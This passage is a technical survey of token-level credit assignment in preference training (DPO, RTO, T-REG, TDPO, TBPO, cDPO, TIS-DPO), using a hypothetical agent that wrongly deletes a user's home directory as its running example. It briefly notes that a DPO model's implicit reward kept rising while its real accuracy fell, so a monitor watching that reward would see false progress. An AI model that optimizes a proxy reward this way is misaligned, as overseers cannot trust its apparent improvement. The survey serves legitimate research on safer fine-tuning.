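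*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same result and includes an extra term that vanishes only when each action fully determines the next state. This condition holds while a model is writing a single tool call, but fails once the tool's output enters the context. The output may be better or worse than could have been predicted, and the token rewards then include this luck.

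### Moving the blame without changing a preference

The right-hand side of the equation for a single token has two parts: the token's own reward, and the change in outlook from $V^*(s_t)$ to $V^*(s_{t+1})$. Preferences between whole responses can't separate them. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state that is zero at the end of a response, and define a new reward:

$$r'(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

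This is potential-based reward shaping. The $\Phi$ terms telescope as the $V^*$ terms did, so the total reward of every response to a prompt shifts by the same constant. An older proof showed that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues build on it to show that shaping also leaves every preference unchanged.

Suppose Ana's agent writes a three-token shell command, where the path counts as one token. Deleting her home directory has a reward of −4, and everything else has a reward of 0. Suppose also that $\Phi$ is −4 in the state after `rm -rf` and 0 in every other state.

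| Command | Original rewards | Shaped rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm` `-rf` `/home/ana` | 0, 0, −4 | 0, −4, 0 | −4 |
| `rm` `-rf` `/tmp/build` | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −4, +4 | 0 |
| `rm` `-r` `/tmp/build` | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The shaped version assigns the entire penalty to the flag `-rf`, which differs from `-r` only in suppressing confirmation prompts, and none to the dangerous path. Yet comparing whole commands cannot distinguish the two versions.

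A trained DPO policy does assign one definite log-ratio to each token. Which token gets the blame depends partly on the habits of the reference model, however. Take the original rewards, with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that picks `-r` and `-rf` equally often and always writes `/tmp/build` after `-r`. The best policy then has these implicit rewards:

| Reference probability of `/home/ana` after `-rf` | Reward of `-rf` | Reward of `/home/ana` | Trained probability of `/home/ana` after `-rf` |
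|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.39 | −3.33 | 1.8% |
| 99% | −2.91 | −0.43 | 64% |

In the second row, the reference model nearly always follows `-rf` with the wrong path, so the smallest correction is to avoid the flag. The trained policy rarely writes `-rf`, but when it does, it still deletes Ana's home directory about two times out of three. Anyone reading the token rewards would conclude that the mistake was the flag rather than the path.

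It is safer to compare a token's reward with that of an alternative in the same position than with the rewards of other tokens in the response. The reward of `/tmp/build` after `-rf` is exactly 4 higher than that of `/home/ana` in both rows, because the two tokens share a context and nothing follows them. If more text follows, the gap also includes the difference in how well the response is expected to continue after each token. When a file path is split into several tokens, that difference is mostly what one wants to know.

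These figures describe a policy that fits preferences among all possible commands. Real data cover very few of those commands, and each preference pair constrains only the difference between two sums of token rewards, so policies with quite different token rewards can fit the same data.

### The salary example

Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 at a job interview and received an offer of $38,000. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. They coloured each token by its implicit reward under the DPO-trained model. The wrong salary and job title stood out, while the remaining tokens had similar values in both summaries. The second error stood out even though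 the first was already in the model's context.

The paper has two similar examples, with "busted knee" inserted into a summary about running and "iPhone" into one about cameras. Rafailov and colleagues call the evidence qualitative and ask for a larger study. All the inserted errors are also rather surprising phrases, and Ren and Sutherland found that DPO tends to take probability away from unlikely tokens whether or not they are wrong. An unusual but correct detail would therefore have been a useful control.

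A second experiment in the paper gives quantitative results, but for whole responses rather than individual tokens. If the token rewards are right, the most probable response under a DPO policy is also the one with the highest total reward. Beam search looks for an approximation of that response by keeping several candidate texts at each step. On 256 held-out posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, five beams raised the win rate against the preferred human-labelled summaries by 10 to 15 per cent over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which suggests that the search was finding text that scored highly because of errors in the reward.

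### Wrong tokens with high rewards

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, knew of no benchmark for the accuracy of token rewards, so they too relied on examples. They looked at three responses from a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When a prompt asked for the word "Test" with only its first letter capitalized, the model answered in all capitals, and the DPO reward for that answer was positive. The reward was also positive for a wrong answer to a question whose correct answer was "one dog", and it was not positive for a correct answer of 4. The paper uses these examples to show the advantages of a competing method, and they can't give an error rate, but in each one the reward failed on the tokens that decided whether the answer was right.

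Database queries are closer to Ana's case because a single wrong name can break them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained ten open models to turn questions into SQL database queries. They used Bird, a benchmark of large professional databases, and labelled sampled queries as right or wrong by running them. DPO on queries without chain-of-thought reasoning lowered the accuracy of six of the ten models. In one query that failed to run, the trained model gave an exceptionally high implicit reward to an incorrect token that never appeared in the training data.

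That is a single example, and the study's measurements are again of whole responses, but they are consistent with it. As training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went on, its accuracy peaked and then fell while the average implicit reward of its own outputs kept rising, so anyone monitoring only that reward would have seen what looked like steady improvement. The share of its queries that failed to run rose from 2.0 per cent before DPO to 19.6 per cent after it.

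Adding written reasoning before each query fixed most of this. All ten models now improved under DPO, and in the Qwen model the implicit reward levelled off at the same time as accuracy. This fits poorly with the view that the penalty should fall on a few tokens, because the reasoning lengthened the average target from 44 tokens to 404, which should have diluted the signal on the query. Many of the mistakes may have started in the planning. Liu and colleagues found that DPO corrected 32.1 per cent of wrongly joined tables when the model reasoned first and 15.6 per cent when it didn't. If Ana's agent has misunderstood which directory is the cache, the token where the error becomes visible may not be the best place to correct it.

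### Using DPO's token rewards in reinforcement learning

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, samples responses from the current policy and adjusts the policy according to their rewards. Standard implementations place the reward model's score on the last token and give every earlier token only the penalty for drift. Zhong and colleagues instead proposed Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which trains a DPO model first and then uses its log-ratios as rewards during PPO. Each token receives

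$$\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ stays frozen and $\pi$ is the policy in training. The last token also receives the score of an ordinary reward model, which helps to prevent extremely long or short responses.

Their theoretical argument for token rewards is that they reduce the search needed to find a good response. Suppose there are 10 possible tokens at each of 20 positions, and a learner wants the response to which a strong model assigns the highest probability. If the learner gets only a score for each whole response, it may have to try all $10^{20}$ responses. If it gets the strong model's log-probability for each token, it can discard every continuation of a bad beginning, and $10^4$ tries are enough when the best response has a probability of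 at least one in a thousand. The argument assumes that the token rewards are correct, which is in doubt for DPO.

Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and varied where in the response the model received the reward. The scores below are win rates on two general instruction-following benchmarks, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Training signal | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
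|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| PPO, reward model's score on the last token | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO, reward on every token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO's rewards collected at the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO's rewards all on the last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RTO with the DPO total subtracted at the end | 27.52 | 19.2 |

The last row is the most informative. Subtracting the DPO total at the end makes each response's total reward equal the reward model's score, so the DPO log-ratios serve only as reward shaping, which in theory doesn't change the best policy. The result is still about as good as full RTO and far better than RTO with all its rewards on the last token, so where credit is placed evidently affects what PPO learns from a finite number of samples. RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

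None of this shows that the DPO rewards fall on the right tokens. Spreading the same total reward evenly across the tokens would also give PPO earlier feedback, and the comparison doesn't include that version.

### Sharing out a reward model's score

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) did include an even spread of the reward across tokens. The paper's own method, Attention Based Credit, needs no DPO model. A reward model is usually a transformer, a network in which each position draws on others through attention weights. The method takes the last layer's weights when the model computes its score, averages them over the attention heads and rescales them to sum to one over the response. A token with attention share $\alpha_t$ then gets $\alpha_t R$ of the total score $R$, so the token rewards add up to the original score.

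The table gives the average reward during training on three tasks, with models ranging from GPT-2 to a 7-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA.

| Task | Score at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, spreading the score evenly across tokens brought most of the gain without identifying which tokens mattered. Some of RTO's advantage may have the same source. For film reviews, spreading the score evenly did worse than giving a single score at the end. Using attention to distribute the score did clearly better than both, perhaps because a few words express most of the sentiment.

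Attention shares are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot separate good parts of a response from bad ones. This could be a serious problem for safety edits. If the reward model gave the response from Ana's agent +2 overall for its clear explanation, but 60 per cent of its attention was on `/home/ana`, the dangerous path would receive +1.2, more than any other token.

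Two later methods avoid this by measuring contributions to the score. *RED* (2024) credits each token with the change in the reward model's score when that token is added to the text. These changes add up to the full score, and a token that lowers the score gets a negative reward even in a response that does well overall. *SCAR* (2025) describes attention as a heuristic proxy for importance and instead uses Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory, to credit each segment of text with its average contribution across different combinations of segments.

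### Token rewards from opposite prompts

T-REG gets its token rewards by asking the reference model to rewrite a response in two directions. One prompt asks for a better version and the other for a worse one, in helpfulness, correctness, coherence or verbosity. The model does not actually write either version. Instead, Zhou and colleagues measure how probable each token of the existing response is under the two prompts. With $p_t^+$ for the probability under the "better" prompt and $p_t^-$ for that under the "worse" one, their formula simplifies to

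$$\hat r_t=\frac{p_t^+}{p_t^++p_t^-}-\frac12$$

If `home` has a probability of 0.20 under the "better" prompt and 0.60 under the "worse" one, its reward is −0.25. Rewards stay between −0.5 and 0.5, which keeps extreme tokens from dominating.

These rewards then enter training as a regularizer, an extra term that steers the solution:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,w\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\sum_t\beta\,\hat r_t\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

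The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the extra term. The weight $w$ is the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ from the DPO gradient, so the term shrinks as the policy learns to separate the pair. The human or automatic label still determines which response is preferred, and the token rewards only guide how the difference between the responses is distributed across tokens.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, T-REG reached a length-adjusted win rate of 50.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.0 for DPO, and a win rate of 40.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 35.9. Replacing the prompted rewards with DPO's own token rewards gave 49.8 and 36.9. The prompted rewards therefore seem somewhat more useful, at least for general instructions, but neither benchmark tests whether a model has stopped doing something dangerous.

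In a matched pair, DPO's gradients for the shared tokens cancel, so training doesn't directly change the probability of the tool name, which helps Ana. The regularizer removes this benefit because it adds its terms for the two responses instead of subtracting one from the other. If `delete_path` happens to be more likely under the "worse" prompt, training lowers its probability once for each response, and the agent may become less likely to delete anything.

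### Different assumptions about credit

Each method would find the dangerous path under some conditions and miss it under others. The failures in the right-hand column follow from how the methods work, not from experimental results.

| Source of token credit | What it assumes | When it could miss `/home/ana` |
|---|---|---|
| DPO log-ratios, as in RTO | Training on whole responses has already put the difference on the right tokens | The policy has learned to avoid an earlier word instead |
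| Attention, as in Chan and colleagues | The tokens that draw the most attention caused the score | The response scores well despite the path |
| Changes in score, as in *RED* | The reward model can judge unfinished text | The score falls only when the command is complete |
| Shapley values, as in *SCAR* | Segments are small enough to be wholly good or bad | One segment holds both the right tool name and the wrong path |
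| Opposite prompts, as in T-REG | The model can tell better from worse when asked | The model does not know that Ana's home directory is off limits |

The last assumption is especially fragile for safety training. If the model already recognized the path as dangerous, it would be less likely to write it. The four qualities named in the T-REG prompts also do not include safety. Adding it to the prompts is easy, but a model that resists making a command more dangerous might give a distorted contrast.

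None of the five methods tests whether a token is decisive by replacing it with a safe alternative. A matched pair already contains that replacement, so one can compare the rewards of `tmp` and `home` after the same slash. Ranking all the tokens of the rejected call by reward, as one might do to turn rewards into loss weights, makes it unclear again whether the path or the flag is decisive.

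## Limiting how far the model drifts at each token

Zeng and colleagues designed Token-level Direct Preference Optimization (TDPO) after noticing that DPO moves the policy away from the reference model much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. They suspected that this makes the policy's output less varied. TDPO limits drift but doesn't single out dangerous tokens, so it helps a safety edit only if it preserves harmless behaviour more than dangerous behaviour.

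### From advantages to a drift term

TDPO treats each next token as a separate decision, like the derivation in *From r to Q*, but assumes that the reference model will write the rest of the response. Let $Q_{\text{ref}}(s,z)$ be the expected total reward from writing token $z$ after the text $s$ and then letting the reference model finish. The advantage $A_{\text{ref}}(s,z)$ is that value minus its average over the reference model's own choices of $z$. At every position, the policy should maximize

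$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[A_{\text{ref}}(s,z)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{Q_{\text{ref}}(s,z)/\beta}$ and divides by a rescaling term $Z(s)$. In DPO the rescaling term depends only on the prompt and cancels between the two responses. Here it depends on all the text so far, which differs between them. Subtracting the average over the reference model's choices removes $Z(s)$ and leaves a KL divergence in its place:

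$$A_{\text{ref}}(s_t,y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

The sum of the KL terms over a response is the sequential forward KL divergence, $D(y)$. "Forward" means that the reference model is the first argument, so its probabilities weight the comparison. The divergence becomes large when the policy assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely under the reference model.

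The advantages of a response add up to its total reward, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. Putting them into the Bradley-Terry model gives the first version of the loss, where $m$ is the usual gap between the two log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta m-\beta\,[D(y_l)-D(y_w)]\big)$$

This loss has an awkward side effect. Because $D(y_w)$ helps to lower it, training can make progress by increasing drift on the chosen response. Zeng and colleagues preferred stability to the extra speed, so their second version stops the gradient there:

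$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_2}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta m-\alpha\beta\,[D(y_l)-\text{sg}(D(y_w))]\big)$$

The operator $\text{sg}$ keeps the value of $D(y_w)$ but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient, so $D(y_w)$ can still change the size of an update but no longer its direction. The new constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the restraint and is 0.5 in most of the experiments.

### The two losses on Ana's path

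Suppose the four options after the first slash have the same probabilities as after one pairwise step in the earlier example, with `tmp` at 0.43 and `home` at 0.20. Suppose also that `build` has risen from 0.80 to 0.85 after `/tmp/`, and `ana` has fallen from 0.90 to 0.60 after `/home/`. In both cases, one other token has the remaining probability. The table leaves out the second slash, the brackets and the shared beginning.

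| | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | KL, chosen | KL, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First path token | 1.05 | −0.92 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last path token | 0.06 | −0.41 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Total | 1.11 | −1.32 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The DPO gap $m$ is 2.44. The first version of TDPO subtracts 0.22 from it, and the second subtracts 0.11 with $\alpha=0.5$. With $\beta=0.1$, the losses are 0.579 for DPO, 0.588 for the first version and 0.584 for the second.

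Every token log-ratio still enters $m$ with a weight of one, as in DPO. The first path token determines which directory the agent deletes, but it adds nothing to the subtracted difference because both responses have the same context at that point and therefore the same KL divergence. Fodeh and colleagues accordingly describe TDPO as mainly a KL reformulation for general alignment. By contrast, Ji and Wan's added penalty applies only to rejected tokens with unusually high log-ratios.

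### What the restraint protects

In the gradient of the second version, the drift term adds a push of $\alpha(q_j-p_j)$ to the logit of each token $j$ at every position of the rejected response, where $p_j$ is the policy's probability for that token and $q_j$ is the reference model's. This pulls the whole distribution back toward the reference model. The push is zero at the start of training, so the first update is the same as DPO's.

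For Ana, the most useful effect is on the tokens that both responses share at the start, including the tool name. DPO puts no direct pressure on the tool name in a matched pair, but updates aimed at the path can still change its probability through the model's shared weights. In the first version of TDPO, the drift terms for shared tokens also cancel. The second version prevents this by stopping the gradient on the chosen side, so training pulls the probability of `delete_path` back toward its original value if it starts to move.

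The restraint also weakens the squeezing effect described by Ren and Sutherland. For a rejected token with no counterpart in the same context, the upward push on each alternative is $(1-\alpha)p_j+\alpha q_j$, instead of $p_j$ under DPO. With $\alpha=0.5$, three steps of the standalone penalty in the four-token example would leave `home`, the original dangerous directory, at about 7 per cent instead of 4, and `etc`, another dangerous directory, at about 70 per cent instead of 75.

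Limiting drift at each token does not directly protect the harmless uses of `/home/ana`. The loss measures drift only in the contexts of its training pairs, while listing Ana's files or saving a report in that directory follows different prompts and tool names. Those uses benefit only if limiting drift in the training contexts also limits it in theirs. Measuring KL divergence on harmless prompts that contain the same path would address the locality test more directly.

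### When the restraint resists the edit

At the first path token, the pairwise gradient pushes the logit of `home` down by 1, and the restraint pushes it up by $\alpha(q_{\text{home}}-p_{\text{home}})$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a reference probability of 0.50, the net downward push shrinks from 1 to 0.75 as the model's probability of `home` falls to zero. With a reference probability of 0.99, it would shrink to about 0.5. The restraint is therefore strongest where the reference model was most likely to write the unwanted token, but at $\alpha=0.5$ it slows the correction without stopping it.

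A large $\alpha$ can stop it. If the logits can move freely, the two pushes balance when

$$p_{\text{home}}=q_{\text{home}}-\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=5$, the probability of `home` would settle at 0.30 and that of `tmp` at 0.35, so the agent would still choose the wrong directory almost as often as the right one. This fits the results of Zeng and colleagues, who tried $\alpha$ values of 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 in a sentiment task and found that higher values made the reward hard to improve.

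Some methods use this resistance deliberately. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) adds a KL penalty on safety-related tokens while fine-tuning a model for other tasks, so that the model keeps its safe behaviour even when 500 of the 5,000 training examples are unsafe. That makes sense when the behaviour to preserve is already safe, but in Ana's case the reference model itself makes the mistake.

Restricting a KL term to a few tokens doesn't guarantee a local change either. *SafeSteer* (2026) trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities on a set of safety tokens. Rescaling those probabilities to sum to one lowered the attack success rate but also cut the general capability of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 4.76 points. According to the paper, this happens because rescaling lets the optimizer inflate the logits of the safety tokens, which takes probability away from the rest of the vocabulary.

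### Experiments with TDPO

In the sentiment task, GPT-2 Large received the beginning of an IMDb film review and had to continue it positively, and a separate classifier scored the result. Zeng and colleagues compared the average score with the average drift from the reference model during training. Both versions of TDPO scored higher than DPO for the same amount of drift, and the second version scored highest. The second version also kept drift on chosen and rejected responses more evenly matched.

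The dialogue experiment used Pythia 2.8B, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH). Accuracy measures agreement with the chosen responses in the test set. Entropy, estimated from 25 samples, measures how varied the model's outputs are. The comparison includes f-DPO, a version of DPO that uses forward instead of reverse KL divergence.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
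| f-DPO, forward KL | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO, first version | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO, second version | 67.33 | 4.915 |

The forward KL divergence seems to account for most of the added variety, since f-DPO has nearly as much variety as TDPO. Most of the gain in accuracy came with the second version of TDPO, which changed both the gradient and the strength of the restraint, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed.

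Neither accuracy nor entropy measures localization. Accuracy can rise because the model answers ordinary questions better, while the delete command stays as dangerous as before. High entropy could even be a bad sign in a tool call, because a policy that spread its probability over a dozen wrong directories would have higher entropy than one that always chose `/tmp/build`.

*TIS-DPO* later compared TDPO with DPO in a way that is closer to a safety test. It trained Mistral-7B on two preference datasets and used the classifier Llama-Guard to judge the model's answers to harmful prompts. TDPO raised the share of safe answers from DPO's 81.2 to 82.3 per cent with one dataset and from 63.3 to 64.8 per cent with the other. Helpfulness scores also rose slightly. These gains are small, and as with ToxEdit, openly harmful prompts are an easier test than Ana's path.

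*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) combined a drift term with extra weight on corrected passages to stop image-reading models from describing objects that weren't there. With LLaVA-1.6, the full method gave a hallucination rate of 4.92 per cent on the Object HalBench benchmark. Removing the drift term raised the rate to 6.08 per cent, and removing the extra weight raised it to 8.55 per cent. The weighting had the larger effect, but the loss gave the weighted term a coefficient of 3 and the drift term only 0.1. As printed, the drift term also has the opposite sign from TDPO's and would reward drift on the rejected response. Unless that is a misprint, the result isn't evidence about TDPO's limit on drift.

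### Preferences between tokens

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *TokenRatio* that TDPO and TIS-DPO, which adds token weights, are still sequence-level models. Both methods add up their token terms and apply the Bradley-Terry model once to the total. Fitting the label well therefore requires only that the total be right, so good choices elsewhere can offset a bad one at a given position.

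Their alternative, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), applies the Bradley-Terry model at every position. It assumes that the token at position $t$ of the chosen response is preferable, given the text before it, to the token at position $t$ of the rejected response, with a probability that depends on the gap between their scores. In the variant TBPO-A the score is the same advantage that TDPO uses. The margin at each position is

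$$u_t=\beta\big[\delta_t-(K_{l,t}-K_{w,t})\big]$$

where $\delta_t$ is the chosen token's log-ratio minus the rejected token's, and $K_{w,t}$ and $K_{l,t}$ are the forward KL divergences at that position of the chosen and rejected responses. For responses of equal length, the first version of TDPO adds up these margins before applying the logistic loss, while TBPO applies a loss to each margin and then averages:

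$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t u_t\Big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TBPO}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(u_t)$$

In the small example above, the two path tokens have margins of 1.97 and 0.25 before multiplication by $\beta$. TDPO adds them to get 2.22, whereas TBPO treats them separately, so a large margin at the first token doesn't weaken the training signal at the second.

The function $\ell$ is chosen from a family of losses based on Bregman divergences, which measure the error in an estimated ratio. This family includes the logistic loss. With the settings in the main experiments, $\ell(u) = (e^{-u}-u-1)/4$. As the margin grows, the gradient of this loss shrinks only to half its initial size, while the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks to zero.

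A second variant, TBPO-Q, uses $Q_{\text{ref}}$ as the score. The rescaling term $Z(s)$ then remains in the margin, and a small network attached to the language model estimates it. Both variants need such a correction because they compare tokens that follow different texts.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model that minimizes the TBPO loss reaches the best policy for TDPO's token-level objective. The proof assumes that the data cover every possible case and that preferences between tokens follow the assumed model. People label only whole responses, so the data can't confirm the second assumption. A rejected response may contain a better explanation than the chosen one and go wrong only in the path, but TBPO would still treat each of its tokens as the worse choice.

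The preference model also gives odd results for near-identical responses. It defines the probability of preferring one partial response to another as the product of the token preferences. If two responses share their first fifty tokens, each with even odds, that probability falls below one in a quadrillion before the responses differ. This product is closer to the chance that a response wins at every position than to the chance that a person prefers it. Nguyen and colleagues describe TBPO more cautiously as a surrogate derived from sequence-level preferences, and acknowledge that better local choices may not be enough.

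### Results and limits of TBPO

The experiments used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, trained on versions of UltraFeedback. The first two results columns show averages over six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The third shows the Llama models' win rates against the preferred responses for 200 HH prompts, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Mistral average | Llama average | HH win rate (%) | Training time |
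|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.59 | 63.82 | 86.50 | not given |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 | 87.50 | 1 h 52 min |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 | 90.50 | 2 h 29 min |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 | 88.00 | 5 h 40 min |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 | 95.50 | 2 h 52 min |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 | 96.00 | 2 h 38 min |

TDPO did better than DPO with Llama but worse with Mistral, so its limit on drift doesn't reliably preserve general ability. TBPO did best with both models. Removing its correction for different preceding texts lowered the Llama average to 68.37, still above TDPO, which suggests that applying the loss at each position helps by itself. Swapping the labels on 10 per cent of the pairs lowered the averages to 67.47 for TBPO-Q and 67.63 for TBPO-A.

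The win rates are less clear. A second judge, Llama 3 70B, also ranked both TBPO variants first, but it scored the model with only supervised fine-tuning at 91.46 per cent and the DPO model at 86.22 per cent. It is hard to use a measure as evidence of safety when preference training can appear to make a model worse on it. As with TDPO, none of the tests checks whether a model avoids a string in one context and keeps using it in another.

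For a matched pair, the shared tokens cancel in TBPO as they do in DPO. TBPO's one clear advantage is that it corrects each path token separately, so easy gains on other tokens don't weaken the correction. But TBPO divides the loss by the number of positions, so a path after 200 shared tokens gets roughly a quarter of the weight of the same path after 50.

Like the weighted loss of Zhu and colleagues, TBPO needs the tokens at each position in the two responses to correspond, and it stops comparing at the end of the shorter response. If Ana's chosen response has 60 tokens and the rejected one has `/home/ana` at token 70, TBPO does not penalize the dangerous path.

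## Finding decisive tokens with a second model

Unlike TDPO and TBPO, some methods give each token its own weight by comparing its probabilities under two models. Usually one model is more likely to produce good responses and the other bad ones, and a token gets more weight when its two probabilities differ. In the delete command, the path gets more weight only if the two models assign it different probabilities.

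### A weight for every token

Let $\rho_{w,t}$ and $\rho_{l,t}$ be the token log-ratios at position $t$ of the chosen and rejected responses. The general token-weighted DPO loss multiplies each by its own weight, $a_{w,t}$ or $a_{l,t}$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t a_{w,t}\,\rho_{w,t}-\beta\sum_t a_{l,t}\,\rho_{l,t}\Big)$$

When every weight equals one, this is DPO. Each response has its own weights, so, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' formula, the tokens of the two responses don't have to correspond position by position.

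Weighting changes a token's coefficient in the gradient from +1 or −1 to $+a_{w,t}$ or $-a_{l,t}$. It also changes how much the token's probability must shift during training, because the weight multiplies $\beta$ at that token. If `tmp` and `home` must account for the whole gap and $\beta=0.1$, weights of ten make the first update ten times as strong, but reduce the change in their probability ratio needed for a 90 per cent preference from 3.5-billion-fold to ninefold.

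In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a loss of this form from a version of RLHF with a separate drift penalty for each token. They point out that heavier tokens have a stricter penalty, which keeps the policy from overshooting on the tokens that dominate the reward.

Separate weights can also undo an advantage of matched pairs. In DPO, the gradients from the tokens that both responses share at the start cancel. With separate weights, a shared token has a net coefficient of $a_{w,t}-a_{l,t}$, so its gradients cancel only if the two weights are equal. If they differ, training directly changes the probability of shared tokens such as `delete_path`.

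### Tracing a wrong solution to one token

cDPO comes from work on mathematics problems. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for the token in a wrong solution after which the model almost never reaches the correct answer. From each token of a wrong solution, they had the model generate 64 completions, called rollouts, and recorded the share with correct final answers. The critical token is the first with a share of zero, provided the share stays below 5 per cent at every later token.

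In one example, the model wrote "owed" where "paid" would usually have led to the right answer. Lin and colleagues examined 100 wrong solutions each from two problem sets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and found a token that met both conditions in all but one. When they made the model choose a different token at that point, about 30 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and the model solved over 90 per cent of the problems at least once in 64 attempts.

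In 65 per cent of the GSM8K solutions and 87 per cent of the MATH solutions, the critical token differed from the error that people had marked. In MATH, the critical token came before the marked error in 56 cases and after it in 31. A solution can be heading towards a wrong answer before it contains a visible mistake, and a model can sometimes recover from a mistake.

Rollouts are expensive, at about 581,000 generated tokens per wrong GSM8K solution. Lin and colleagues therefore trained two models to approximate them. They sampled 64 solutions per problem and fine-tuned a positive model on one correct solution to each. They fine-tuned a negative model on wrong solutions, choosing those with the most common wrong answers. With $P^+$ and $P^-$ for the two models' probabilities, the score of a token in a rejected solution is

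$$s_t=\frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{P^+(y_t)^2}{P^-(y_t)}$$

where $Z$ makes the scores of all possible tokens at that position sum to one. This is the formula at the setting used in the experiments. A low score marks a token that the positive model avoids and the negative model favours. The rejected token then gets the weight $1-s_t$, while every chosen token keeps a weight of one.

However, the score measures more than disagreement. If the two models agree completely, $s_t$ is the probability they share, so a harmless word with a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1 that even the most dangerous token can get. The weights therefore reflect how unpredictable a token is at least as much as how dangerous it is.

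Averaged over three models, cDPO solved 77.2 per cent of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 70.5 for DPO and 75.4 for RPO, which adds a supervised loss on the chosen solution. On a MATH test set, cDPO solved 33.4 per cent, DPO 29.4 and RPO 32.3. Much of the gain over DPO may have come from keeping the chosen solution likely. Under cDPO, a token shared by both responses has a net coefficient of $1-(1-s_t)=s_t$, so training makes shared beginnings more likely, much as RPO's extra loss does.

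### Why safety data are harder

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, which makes thousands of rollouts practical. Harmful text has no final answer to check, and a classifier that judges it will make errors. If the classifier wrongly passes 5 per cent of unsafe completions, and every completion after some token is unsafe, the chance that it labels all 64 correctly is only about 4 per cent. The rule that a critical token must score exactly zero would therefore miss nearly all such tokens.

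Tool calls are closer to mathematics, because a program can check the result. It could run Ana's command in a disposable copy of her file system and see whether her home directory survives. The rollouts might still not identify `home` as the decisive token, because the agent could go on to write `/home/ana/project/build`, a cache that is safe to delete. The first token that makes the loss unavoidable might be the closing quotation mark.

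### Importance-sampling weights

*TIS-DPO* starts from an ideal dataset in which the token at every position has the same expected reward $R^*$, which would justify treating tokens equally. Real data lack this property, but importance sampling can estimate an average over one distribution by reweighting samples from another.

Let $D(y)$ be the probability of token $y$ in the real data after a given text, and $r(y)$ its reward. The ideal distribution $D^*$ is the one closest to $D$ in KL divergence that has an expected reward of $R^*$ and sums to one. With a Lagrange multiplier for each of these two constraints, $\mu$ and $\lambda$, the solution satisfies

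$$\log\frac{D^*(y)}{D(y)}+1+\lambda+\mu\,r(y)=0$$

Solving for $D^*$ gives

$$D^*(y)=\frac{D(y)}{w(y)},\qquad w(y)=k\,e^{\mu r(y)}$$

where $k$ collects the constants. An average over the ideal data is therefore an average over the real data with each term divided by $w$. In the training objective, this divides each token's advantage by $w$. Expressing the advantage through the best policy moves $w$ to the other side of the equation, where it multiplies the token log-ratio. That is how $w$ becomes the weight in the loss. This step treats $w$ as fixed at each position, although the formula makes it depend on the token. The full loss also has TDPO's drift term with the same weights, but removing it made little difference.

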